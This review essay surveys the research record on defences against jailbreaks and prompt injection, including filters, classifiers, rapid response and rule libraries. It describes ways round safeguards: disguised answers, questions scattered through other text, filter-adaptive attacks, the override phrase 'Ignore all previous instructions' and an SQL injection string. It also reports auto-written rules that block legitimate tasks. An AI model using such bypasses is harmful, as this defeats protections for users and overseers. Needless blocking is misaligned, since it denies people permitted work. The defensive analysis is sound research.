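|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 72% | 24% |
| SmoothLLM, four copies | 5% | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% |

The perplexity filter blocked every prompt with a suffix and none of those made from recombined sentences. One would expect this of a defence built on an artefact, since it has nothing to detect when the artefact is absent. SmoothLLM did slightly better because perturbing the prompt still disrupted some of the readable attacks. However, when the team ran each model on the same prompts with and without SmoothLLM, the defence lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna but not on Llama 2.

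The guard model judges meaning, so it should not depend on how a prompt looks, and it did very well against recombined sentences. It did much worse against the rewriting attack, although that attack tried only about 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that 81% of attempts against the guard still failed. But 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard contributed little against this attack. (The comparison slightly favours the attacker, whose search against the guard started from the prompts found without it.)

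Together, all seven safeguards cut the success rate of recombined-sentence attacks on Vicuna to 2.3%. They also refused 83% of a matched set of harmless prompts and 398 of 400 from another set, so the protected model was unusable. Without the guard, the other six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, while the best of those six alone let through 65%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated 47% for this smaller stack by counting the requests on which the attack beat each of the six safeguards separately. They conclude that such estimates are too optimistic because safeguards interact. Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation, which is that the attack is partly random. Even two runs on the undefended model succeed on somewhat different requests. Each run succeeds on 74% of requests and their results have a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula above both succeed on about 67%. That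 is a gap of seven points without any safeguards, compared with seven to nine points for pairs of safeguards.

For the same reason, the team could not show that any two safeguards shared a weakness. Two safeguards' failures overlapped no more than those of two runs against the undefended model, and the overlap arose mostly because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. The experiments used two small, old models and an automated grader that sometimes disagreed with human judgement. The results are better evidence of how safeguards respond to different attacks than of how secure current products are.

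### Cheaper re-tests

In 2017 and 2018, breaking an image defence usually required an expert to understand it and write a new attack. Language models can now do part of that work. In the re-test by Nasr and colleagues, the search attacker's median number of queries before a first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence, a tiny fraction of the trial runs GCG needs. The medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, and the query counts don't include the computation used to run the attacking model.

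In 2026, several teams turned re-tests of this kind into reusable tools. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts AgentDojo so that a language model rewrites the injections within a small query budget, without the large-scale search or specially trained attackers of earlier work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) already lists attacks written by language models or agents as one of four established styles of adaptive attack.

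Automated tests can differ in strength. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a separate re-test in which the average attack success rate on the small model Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign were among the best defences in the static test, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is well below the 71% to 96% in the 2025 study. The two studies used different models and attacks, so a defence that passes one automated test may still fail a harder one.

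The same paper attributes the failures to two faults. Some defences judge each piece of text in isolation without checking whether the resulting action serves the user's task, and adversarial training fails when its examples cover too few attack strategies. Only the second fault closely matches the complaint that defences rely on attack-specific artefacts.

### Defences that survived

The defences that have held up best limit what the model can do, so they don't need to recognise an attack. Nasr and colleagues left one such group, "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, out of their search tests. In these systems the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection cannot add a new step. The attack would have failed by design in most of the chosen scenarios. The failure of all twelve defences therefore partly reflects which ones the team tested. The team notes that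 this design suits only some tasks and noticeably reduces what an agent can do. For example, an agent that must read a message to find out what to do next cannot complete its plan beforehand.

*AutoDojo* supports the general idea. Some defences still protected against its adaptive attack, especially those that restrict the system around the model. Attacks worked considerably better when the user's request was vague, perhaps because more actions could then be part of the task.

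*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested defences meant to keep embedded secrets from leaking. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret under their default safety settings. One defence, ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Protecting secrets is easier than most such problems because the defender knows exactly what must not get out, and a program cannot check for dangerous advice in the same way.

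These defences have an advantage over a gibberish filter because they restrict actions the attack requires. An attacker who wants an agent to send an email can reword the injection indefinitely, but the agent still has to send the email. A rule about that action can still be too loose, or an attacker may get the same result through an action it permits. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a common test for systems of this type, including CaMeL and the open-source Progent, with attackers who know the rules and try to manipulate any person asked to approve an action. It describes the systems' resistance to strong, optimised attacks as still unknown.

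## Filters that are updated as new attacks appear

Restricting what a model can do works for an agent with a well-defined task, but a general chatbot has to answer questions about almost anything. Companies therefore still rely on filters, although the 2025 re-test of twelve defences showed that determined attackers can usually get past a fixed one. Some researchers accept this and try to stay ahead in the arms race. They think a filter doesn't have to last if the defender can replace it faster and with less effort than attackers need to find new ways through.

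### Rapid response

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a routine for repairing a filter after a new jailbreak appears:

1. The company that runs the chatbot notices one or more successful examples of the jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind each example, then writes many similar prompts that ask for other harmful things.
3. The company retrains its filter on these prompts, mixed with harmless ones, and puts it back into service.

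They tested the routine on three chat models, each behind Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. The language model made 1,000 attempts to write variants of each of six jailbreak strategies. The team then attacked the retrained filter with new prompts that used the same strategies, and with modified strategies that were not in its training examples. For one strategy, which hid requests in a code, the training examples used the Caesar cipher or ASCII numbers, and the modified version used Morse code.

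After one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the strategies it had seen and by 93.6% for the modified ones. When the team retrained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both tests, compared with 1.3% when the team used all the generated variants.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model use the examples to write regular expressions that match the attacks. This automates the kind of rule that Kolter thought companies had written against the published GCG string. With a single example of each strategy, these rules cut the success rate of seen attacks more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse against the modified attacks.

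Retraining barely increased refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. But the retraining data also included WildChat prompts, so the filter may refuse harmless prompts from other sources more often.

The modified attacks were a limited test, because the team chose them in advance and did not adapt them to the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about rapid response may find ways to exploit it. Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first attack, and the experiment assumed that the company could recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if not in time to block it.

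### Constitutional Classifiers

Rapid response starts from an attack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a filter that instead starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). For chemical weapons, the forbidden content includes how to acquire, purify or scale up production of restricted chemicals, while the permitted content includes school chemistry and lists of common medicines.

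A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team then translates and paraphrases this material and rewrites it in known jailbreak styles. They also describe known jailbreaks to a model and ask it to invent new attacks. They use all this data to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The answer classifier gives a score after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

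The jailbreak styles are artefacts, unlike the forbidden content itself, such as the bomb-making instructions in the earlier example of an answer filter. Here the styles help the classifiers recognise the same content in different forms. When a new danger or attack appears, the team can edit the list or add a style, then generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. About 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

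None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level, and none answered more than five in as much detail as the unprotected model. Many of the better reports exploited the automated grading, either by making the question sound harmless or by getting answers so long that they happened to cover many points in the marking scheme.

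However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. The team then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content and a forbidden list covering only chemical weapons. This version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation than the model alone. In an automated test with jailbreak styles left out of the training data, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%.

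The two sets of results describe different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype with the 44% refusal rate, but only automated tests covered the practical version. The practical version's low refusal rate also depended on its narrow subject. When the team used the improved method with the prototype's wider list, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### The 2026 successor

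*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the original design that further testing revealed. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through something harmless, such as a long computer program, and asks the model to reassemble and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the user has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavourings". The answer classifier processed the answer without the question, so it could not identify what the disguised words meant.

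The original design relied on harmful answers looking harmful on their own, but an attacker can use a disguised answer as long as they can decode it. Two attacks of this kind reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49.0% in the other, so an attacker might get a bad answer. Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

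They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This was more robust but took 50% more computation, so they first screened exchanges with a classifier that needed less computation and ran the exchange classifier only on those it flagged. Jain and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement in 2023, with a perplexity filter as the first check.

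In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer. If ψ_t stands for those numbers at token t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

where training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This takes almost no extra computation. The system averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word does not stop an answer. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. For these exchanges, the final score combines the two:

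z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

where each z is a score before its conversion to a probability.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and a universal jailbreak gets it to answer all eight at that level. The last column gives the amount of computation each design needs relative to the original.

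| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

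The reduction in computation is large and well supported. The evidence that the final version is safer is weaker, although testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking it. If it had the original design's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, testers would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the original design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

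Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

All these figures come from Anthropic. Still, the repair did more than add the latest attack to a training set. Reading the question and answer together removes an assumption that both kinds of attack had exploited, and it should make many other disguises harder to use. But the repair required a new design, so it was slower than rapid response is meant to be.

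### How much a fixed filter adds

Researchers have tested many published attacks only on the model itself, without a filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten attacks against six filters, including OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard. Almost every attack could be caught by at least one of the filters.

That result is partly due to over-blocking. PromptGuard, one of the most effective filters, also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test, so it could not tell attacks from ordinary requests. Llama Guard did much better on requests without a jailbreak, catching 96% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o3 model, acting as a filter, caught 99% but wrongly flagged 14%, and took about seven seconds per exchange. The harmless prompts were on sensitive topics, such as the history of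 bomb technology, so these filters would probably flag less everyday traffic. *SoK* recommends judging filters on false alarms and added delay as well as on the attacks they stop.

Xin and colleagues also adapted an attack called TAP to OpenAI's moderation service. TAP uses a language model to write a jailbreak and revise it over several rounds. Without a filter, it succeeded 97.6% of the time against the open model Mistral-7B. With the moderation service as a filter, the original attack succeeded 28.4% of the time, while the adapted version, which kept revising the jailbreak until the answer also passed the filter, succeeded 88.3% of the time.

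A preliminary experiment tested one attack against one filter and one target. Successful attempts took 2.5 rounds on average when the attack adapted, up from 1.8. The paper concludes that filters make jailbreaking meaningfully harder, but the additional rounds are little extra work for an automated attacker.

### Rules written after each failure

In *Self-Evolving Defense*, a preprint from September 2026, Le, Gondi and colleagues describe this as an imbalance in learning, because an attacker learns from every failed attempt while a fixed filter does not change in response to the attacks it faces. They ran two adaptive attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, on an agent built on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Llama Guard 3 reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate from 98% to 97.9% and X-Teaming's from 50% to 39.9%.

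Their defence keeps a library of written rules and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It updates the library after each task:

1. A judge, which is another copy of the same language model, reads the whole record of what the agent did. If it finds no harm, the library stays the same.
2. If it finds harm, the system stores the record and writes one or more rules from it. Each rule states when it applies, what to look for and how to respond.
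3. The system compares a new rule with similar ones already in the library. It may merge two rules that say the same thing, or write a more general rule that covers several specific ones.
4. When the next request arrives, the system picks up to three relevant rules, along with the general rules above them, and adds them to the agent's instructions.

The general rules are meant to catch variants that no specific rule covers. The table shows the results on HarmBench, where "best fixed defence" is whichever of the four that Le and colleagues tested performed best for that model and attack.

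| Model | Attack | No defence | Best fixed defence | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

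The advantage is very large on DeepSeek-V4-Flash but small on Kimi K3, where the best fixed defence had already halved X-Teaming's success rate.

Another experiment tested how much continued updating helped. Against X-Teaming on GLM-5.2, the cumulative attack success rate was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% when the library stopped changing after the first 100 harmful requests, and 9.4% when it kept growing. Most of the benefit came from the early rules. This may be because each test used one kind of attacker throughout, so later attacks resembled earlier ones. Real attackers may change their methods more abruptly, and Le and colleagues accept that their defence may work less well on attacks unlike those it has seen.

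Automatic rule-writing also produces bad rules. Some legitimate tasks involve steps that look harmful in isolation, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge marked such tasks as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate work. On one set of harmless tasks, the agent's score fell from 67.3% to 63.1%. The system also writes no rule for an attack that the judge fails to recognise. An attacker might try to plant misleading records, and Le and colleagues cite work in which poisoned memories compromised other agents that learn from experience.

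The preprint is so recent that other teams have had little chance to attack the defence. The attackers in the preprint refined their prompts using the agent's answers, but an attacker who could read the rules might do better.

### How long a system stays exposed

A simple calculation shows what an updated defence has to achieve. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any measured system. Suppose a new working attack appears every T days and each repair takes r days, counted from the first use of the attack. If the attacks are evenly spaced and r is no greater than T, then

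share of time exposed = r / T

If a new attack appears every 30 days and each repair takes 3 days, the system is exposed 10% of the time. That rises to 75% if a new attack appears every 4 days, even though repairs are no slower.

Real attacks arrive irregularly, and some periods of exposure overlap. If attacks arrive at random with the same average spacing, the share of time exposed is 1 − e^(−r/T), or about 10% in the first case and 53% in the second, so the general pattern is the same.

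Detection time matters as much as retraining time. If a new attack arrives every 30 days, and defenders take 12 days to notice each one and 3 days to retrain the filter, the system is exposed half the time. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may go unnoticed for much longer.

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue that attackers will usually win such a race because a new jailbreak takes far fewer resources than a new defence. Bloggers maintain lists of working jailbreaks, and language models can write more. By their account, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months. They compare jailbreaks to attacks that corrupt a computer's memory through programs written in C and C++, which decades of research have failed to stop. The lasting remedies were to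 use languages that prevent such errors or to prove the code correct.

T is small when an attack takes little effort. Attackers can reduce T further by adding people or computing power, and the defender then has to shorten r by the same factor to stay level. Every hurried update also risks blocking more harmless requests.

The argument rests on analogy, and Williams-King and colleagues did not measure the effort required on either side. The experiments suggest that this effort depends heavily on the defence. TAP needed less than one extra round on average to get past OpenAI's moderation service. Testers who found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's rebuilt original design reported spending an average of 27 hours on it, and the only one found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A repair that blocks a whole family of attacks also increases T, because the next attacker has to find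 a different idea instead of rewording the old one. In rapid response, one example of a strategy was often enough to block modified versions of it, although nobody had tailored those versions to the new filter.

Defenders can also make attacks harder without improving the filter. Attackers usually fail many times before succeeding, so a company can ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter. A banned user has to start again with a new account, whereas red-teamers in a bounty programme can keep trying after the filter blocks them. This may work, but how well depends on how easily attackers can open new accounts or spread their attempts across many. Attackers may also be able to practise on an open model, although Meade and colleagues found that suffixes made on one model often fail on another. Bans don't stop someone who copies a finished jailbreak and succeeds on the first attempt.

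### When a short exposure is tolerable

Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm. If a chatbot repeats a swear word or writes an insulting poem, the company can apologise and repair the filter before much damage is done. The same applies to spam or fraud that depends on generating many messages, since a repair after three days prevents most of the messages an attacker would have sent over a year.

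A short exposure may also be tolerable when an attacker needs help over a long period. Someone attempting a difficult laboratory process might need to return for weeks with questions about failed experiments, and each repair to the filter would interrupt them. Sharma and colleagues make a related argument about processes with many steps. Their best tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model only as an illustration, and an attacker could retry a question or fill some gaps from other sources.

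But a universal jailbreak removes that protection while it works. An attacker who already has a list of questions could ask them all in an afternoon and save the answers, so a 3-day repair would come too late. Retraining a filter cannot take back instructions for making a weapon or undo an agent's irreversible act, such as sending a password to a thief. For harms like these, the defender has to prevent every successful attack, so a low average exposure offers little reassurance.

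Low-stakes failures can still serve as a warning. If people usually try a new jailbreak on harmless or mildly offensive requests before anyone uses it for something dangerous, the company has a chance to repair the filter in time. It gets no such warning if an attacker finds a jailbreak privately and immediately uses it for something dangerous.

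## Whether a defence's lasting value can be judged when it is published

Researchers and reviewers have to judge a new defence before most of the attacks on it exist, whereas a company can repair a filter after an attack. In 2023, Jain and colleagues argued that simple defences for language models deserved study because attacks on text were still poorly understood. Their critics think ten years of failed image defences already show that such work leads to failure. Older branches of computer security offer another test, since people have had decades to see which of their defences lasted.

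### The argument for studying weak defences

Researchers who work on images give little credit to a defence that fails against an attacker with full knowledge of it. Jain and colleagues accept that judgement but give a different reason for it. They think image researchers have nothing left to learn from such defences, because an attacker who adds the defence to the loss and follows the gradient usually wins.

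With text, nobody could be so sure of the result. The optimisers of 2023 struggled to beat even a perplexity filter, and Jain and colleagues thought this weakness might disappear quickly or might not. In its strongest form, their argument runs:

1. A weak defence is worth studying when researchers cannot predict how it will fail.
2. They can predict this for images, because gradient attacks on images are reliable.
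3. No optimiser for text was comparably reliable in 2023.
4. Image results therefore could not settle which text defences would hold, and testing them would teach researchers something.

Jain and colleagues' conclusion is only about the value of study, which they wrote would last "until optimizers and adaptive attacks for LLMs are better understood". They also listed questions that such study might answer, including whether anyone could prove that an attack on a given defence needs a minimum amount of computation.

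The claim about images is a little too strong. Jain and colleagues themselves mention a 2022 defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, which nobody had broken when they wrote. There were hints in two analyses, though, that attacking it merely took a lot of computation. One-step adversarial training had also looked like a dead end until 2020. Experts can be wrong about when a line of work will yield no more insights, which makes it riskier to write off defences for text.

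### Unknown, likely and worth pursuing

Three claims about a new defence are easy to confuse: that nobody knows whether it will produce a lasting idea, that it probably will, and that researchers should spend time on it. Jain and colleagues argue that the work is worth pursuing and that its results are unknown, but they never claim that success is likely.

Ignorance alone does not make work worth pursuing. Suppose a defence has a probability p of producing a lasting idea worth V, a failure teaches something worth L, and the work costs C, including whatever the researchers would otherwise have done. The work is worth pursuing if

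p · V + (1 − p) · L > C

With invented figures of p = 0.02, V = 100, L = 3 and C = 4, all but p measured in months of research, the left side is 2 + 2.94 = 4.94. This is more than C, so the work is worthwhile. If researchers learn only a third as much from a failure, L is 1 and the left side falls to 2.98. The work is then no longer worthwhile, even though the chance of a lasting idea is the same.

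Jain and colleagues' argument depends mostly on L, because they expected to learn from weak text defences even if the defences failed. Critics can reply that p is very small, that L is smaller than it looks, or that other work would be a better use of the time.

### Ten years of image research as evidence

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) saw the pattern from image research starting again. One of their experiments challenges the idea that text is fundamentally different from images. They attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat by changing its embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, without limiting the size of the changes. The model began to comply with every harmful request in a standard set after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes through the network, far less computation than a GCG search requires.

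So the model was as easy to manipulate as an image classifier, and the attacker's only real difficulty was finding suitable tokens. That difficulty still matters for a closed chatbot, since its users can send only text. But a defence that depends on it could fail as soon as somebody finds a better way to search for those tokens.

The same team then chose a published defence against GCG, erase-and-check, which had appeared soon after the attack. Its guarantee applies only if the safety filter recognises the request as harmful. They replaced a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities with one for a script that can "do things" in software, and used GCG to steer the model back to the original topic. The model's reply included a promise of the exploit script, and the filter flagged neither the request nor the suffix. The theorem behind the guarantee still held, because the attack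 was outside its scope. This was only one example, and the printed answer soon turns to grouping web addresses, so an attacker might have learned nothing useful from it.

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presents the history of research on adversarial images as a warning. Researchers had written over 9,000 papers in ten years about a problem that any five-year-old can solve. In 2020, he was optimistic because the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack had been rising roughly linearly, but it levelled off over the next four years.

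Carlini agreed with a questioner that text might be easier to defend than images, since a prompt might contain a thousand words while an image classifier takes about a million continuous numbers. He was more worried about testing. He could find out within two days whether an image defence worked, but he didn't think anyone could do that for a language-model defence.

Carlini agrees with Jain and colleagues that text attacks are immature. Jain and colleagues see this as a reason to run more experiments, but Carlini concludes that the experiments may not reveal whether a defence works, in which case L is small.

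Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give grounds for his concern. Most collections of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. In their tests on one Llama model with a system message, GCG's success rate also ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on small technical choices such as the chat template and the numerical precision. A defence that appears to lower the success rate by ten points may therefore have had no effect.

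Testing defences has become easier than some critics expected. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues noted that other researchers had broken more than 50 image defences, but predicted that the same was unlikely to happen with language models because testing took too much time and computation. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defences, often needing fewer than a hundred queries for the first success. When testing is easier, researchers can learn more from a weak defence because they can find out how it fails.

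Schwinn and colleagues also point out that a classifier can judge the meaning of requests and answers in ordinary language, whereas image detectors had to find tiny changes with no meaning of their own. They cite strong results for such classifiers. This advantage is a good reason not to apply the record of image defences to every text defence, but it only helps filters that judge content, not those that look for gibberish.

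A 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts objects to jailbreak papers that only slightly improve a known attack. It compares jailbreak research with older research on software vulnerabilities and recommends looking for new kinds of weakness. According to the post, showing that a small change to an attack beats an updated safeguard adds little, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place. The same reasoning counts against papers that propose such patches.

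The post also includes a reply from colleagues, who think incremental work attracts people to the subject and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. The post's author largely agrees but would prefer people to explore more promising problems when they can. The disagreement is about C, the value of what researchers could have done instead.

The record of image defences is strong evidence that a new defence will probably fail and that its designers' figures will probably be too optimistic. It is weaker evidence about how a particular text defence will fail. Jain and colleagues' argument requires only that how a text defence will fail is uncertain.

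### The demand for future-proof defences

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that the lessons of the image era have made reviewers too strict. By their account, a defence must protect an isolated model almost perfectly and be "futureproof", or the community considers it unworthy of further study. Even without evidence, reviewers often suspect that the designers tested too little, and the designers have no time to run new experiments before the decision. Reviewers are much less strict with attack papers about whether anyone could carry out the attack.

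Eykholt and colleagues give an example of what this standard excludes. Attackers usually send a model many nearly identical images while searching for one that works, so a company could watch for this pattern. The team tested a detector called Blacklight, which compares each query with the last 50. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, it caught 93 of 100 PGD attacks before they succeeded, and 87 of 100 attacks that used only the classifier's outputs.

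Repeated queries are an artefact that an attacker can avoid by preparing the image on a private copy of the model, and Eykholt and colleagues accept that only a robust model helps in that case. They also tried hiding the search among harmless images. PGD's successes rose from 7 to 25 out of 100 with 35 harmless rounds between attack rounds, and the attack almost always succeeded with longer gaps. They still see value in delaying the attack, because it gives the company time to respond.

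Their complaint is partly fair and partly doubtful. An adaptive test requires the designers to adjust existing attacks to their defence, which they can do before publication. It doesn't require the defence to survive unknown future attacks. But a reviewer who rejects a paper on suspicion alone has no evidence that the defence fails, and in effect treats a defence of unknown value as worthless.

### Lakatos on new research programmes

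The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos considered a similar problem in the 1970s when he asked how long scientists should tolerate failure, though Jain and colleagues don't appeal to him. He judged scientific work in long series of related theories, which he called research programmes. Each programme has a core of ideas that its supporters keep, surrounded by assumptions that they change when a prediction fails.

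Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its changes predict new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be correct. A programme degenerates if, after each failure, its supporters only adjust it to fit what they already know. He wanted critics to treat new programmes leniently, because even good ones can take decades to produce results.

Kolter's text-matching rule for one published GCG string is an example of a degenerating change in this sense, because it predicts nothing about the next string. But supporters of the perplexity filter could predict that attackers would struggle to make GCG suffixes both fluent and effective, and the informed attack that Jain and colleagues ran supported this prediction. An artefact-based defence can therefore be progressive for a time.

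Lakatos set no deadline by which a research programme must succeed. Paul Feyerabend objected that his standard therefore gives no advice, because if it is reasonable to wait, it is always reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos replied that people may stay with a failing programme as long as they admit its record, but that journals and funders may reasonably turn them away. On this view, a researcher may keep studying weak defences, but reviewers need not accept every paper about them.

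The comparison with physics is imperfect because attackers, unlike nature, can change their methods in response to published research. A prediction about them can therefore be correct in 2023 and false in 2025. This makes past success weaker evidence in security than in physics, unless the prediction would hold whatever the attacker did.

### Canaries, signatures and parameterised queries

C programs often store user input in a fixed-size block of memory called a buffer. If the program doesn't check the input's length, a long input can run past the end of the buffer and overwrite the return address, where the computer continues when the current function finishes. In 1996, the hacker Aleph One explained in *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* how an attacker can use this to run their own code.

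Two years later, Crispin Cowan and colleagues introduced StackGuard, which places a check value, called a canary, between the buffer and the return address and stops the program if the value has changed. StackGuard is artefact-based by the test for artefacts, because it detects a trace of one exploit pattern, and an attacker can corrupt other parts of memory without changing the canary.

Attackers did find ways around the canary. On 64-bit Linux, it usually contains 56 random bits, so guessing them all at once could take up to 2⁵⁶ attempts (about 7 × 10¹⁶). But some servers replace a crashed process with a new one that has the same canary. An attacker can then guess one byte at a time and watch for crashes, which takes at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts.

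Even so, the major compilers still offer canaries, and many operating systems use them widely. They slow programs down very little, and a changed canary almost always means something has gone wrong. They also often force the attacker to find a second flaw. Anyone could have measured the slowdown and the false alarm rate in 1998. The windowed perplexity filter, by contrast, flagged almost 9% of ordinary instructions.

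Malware signatures are closer to the filters that companies update after each jailbreak. A signature is typically a sequence of bytes from a known malicious program. By the early 1990s, virus writers had tools that changed a virus's bytes with every copy, so a fixed sequence no longer matched. Antivirus companies added other methods but kept signatures, because old malware still circulates and an exact match is quick and reliable. The practice of collecting samples and sending out updates has lasted much longer than most individual signatures.

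Parameterised queries were a more complete success. Suppose a website looks up a user by inserting whatever the visitor types into this database command:

SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '…'

SQL injection exploits programs that insert what a visitor types directly into a database command. If the command looks up a user by name, a visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes its condition always true, and the database returns every user. Some developers tried to block suspicious characters and words, and attackers responded with different spellings and encodings. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database has already fixed the command's structure, so it treats anything the visitor types as a name.

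Placeholders ended such injections wherever programmers used them for all their values. A placeholder usually can't stand for the name of a table, and SQL injection survives in programs that still paste text into commands. But people could see from the design why rewording the attack would not help, without waiting to see what attackers would try.

These three examples show that a defence can remain useful after attackers learn to evade it, if it needs few resources and rarely interferes with legitimate use. They are famous partly because they lasted, so they are not evidence of how often simple defences last.

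### Signs visible at publication

A reader can check the threat model as soon as a paper appears. Schwinn and colleagues (2023) list details that a threat model for a language model should specify, such as which parts of the prompt the attacker may change, how many tokens they may use, whether they can also send images, and what answer they want. They warn that a defence with a narrow threat model is more likely to fail when someone relaxes it. The reader can ask whether a real attacker has any reason to respect each limit. For example, someone who wants bomb-making instructions has no reason to change only the end of the prompt.

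An adaptive test by the designers is a weaker sign than it seems, because most designers will publish only if their defence passes. Suppose that one defence in ten really works, that all the working ones pass, and that 90% of the others pass too. The chance that a defence works, given that it has passed, is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 11%

so the test has told us almost nothing. If the test is strong enough that only 20% of the bad defences pass, the figure rises to about 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the strength of the test matters more than its presence. The absence of any adaptive test is more informative, since it leaves no reason to expect the defence to hold.

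Good results against fixed attacks should carry very little weight. *AutoDojo* tests the filter PIGuard on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Against fixed injections, the filter cut the attack success rate to 0.0%, but the rate had been below 10% without any defence. With the filter in place, the adaptive attack raised the rate to 8.2%. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, which anyone could have measured at publication.

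The best sign that a defence will have lasting value is a guarantee that doesn't depend on the form of the attack. SmoothLLM's theorem assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working when enough of its characters are changed, so a reader could see in 2023 that it would not cover attacks that survive such changes. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers any added tokens, up to a maximum number. Parameterised queries, which defend against SQL injection, have a guarantee that covers every possible input value.

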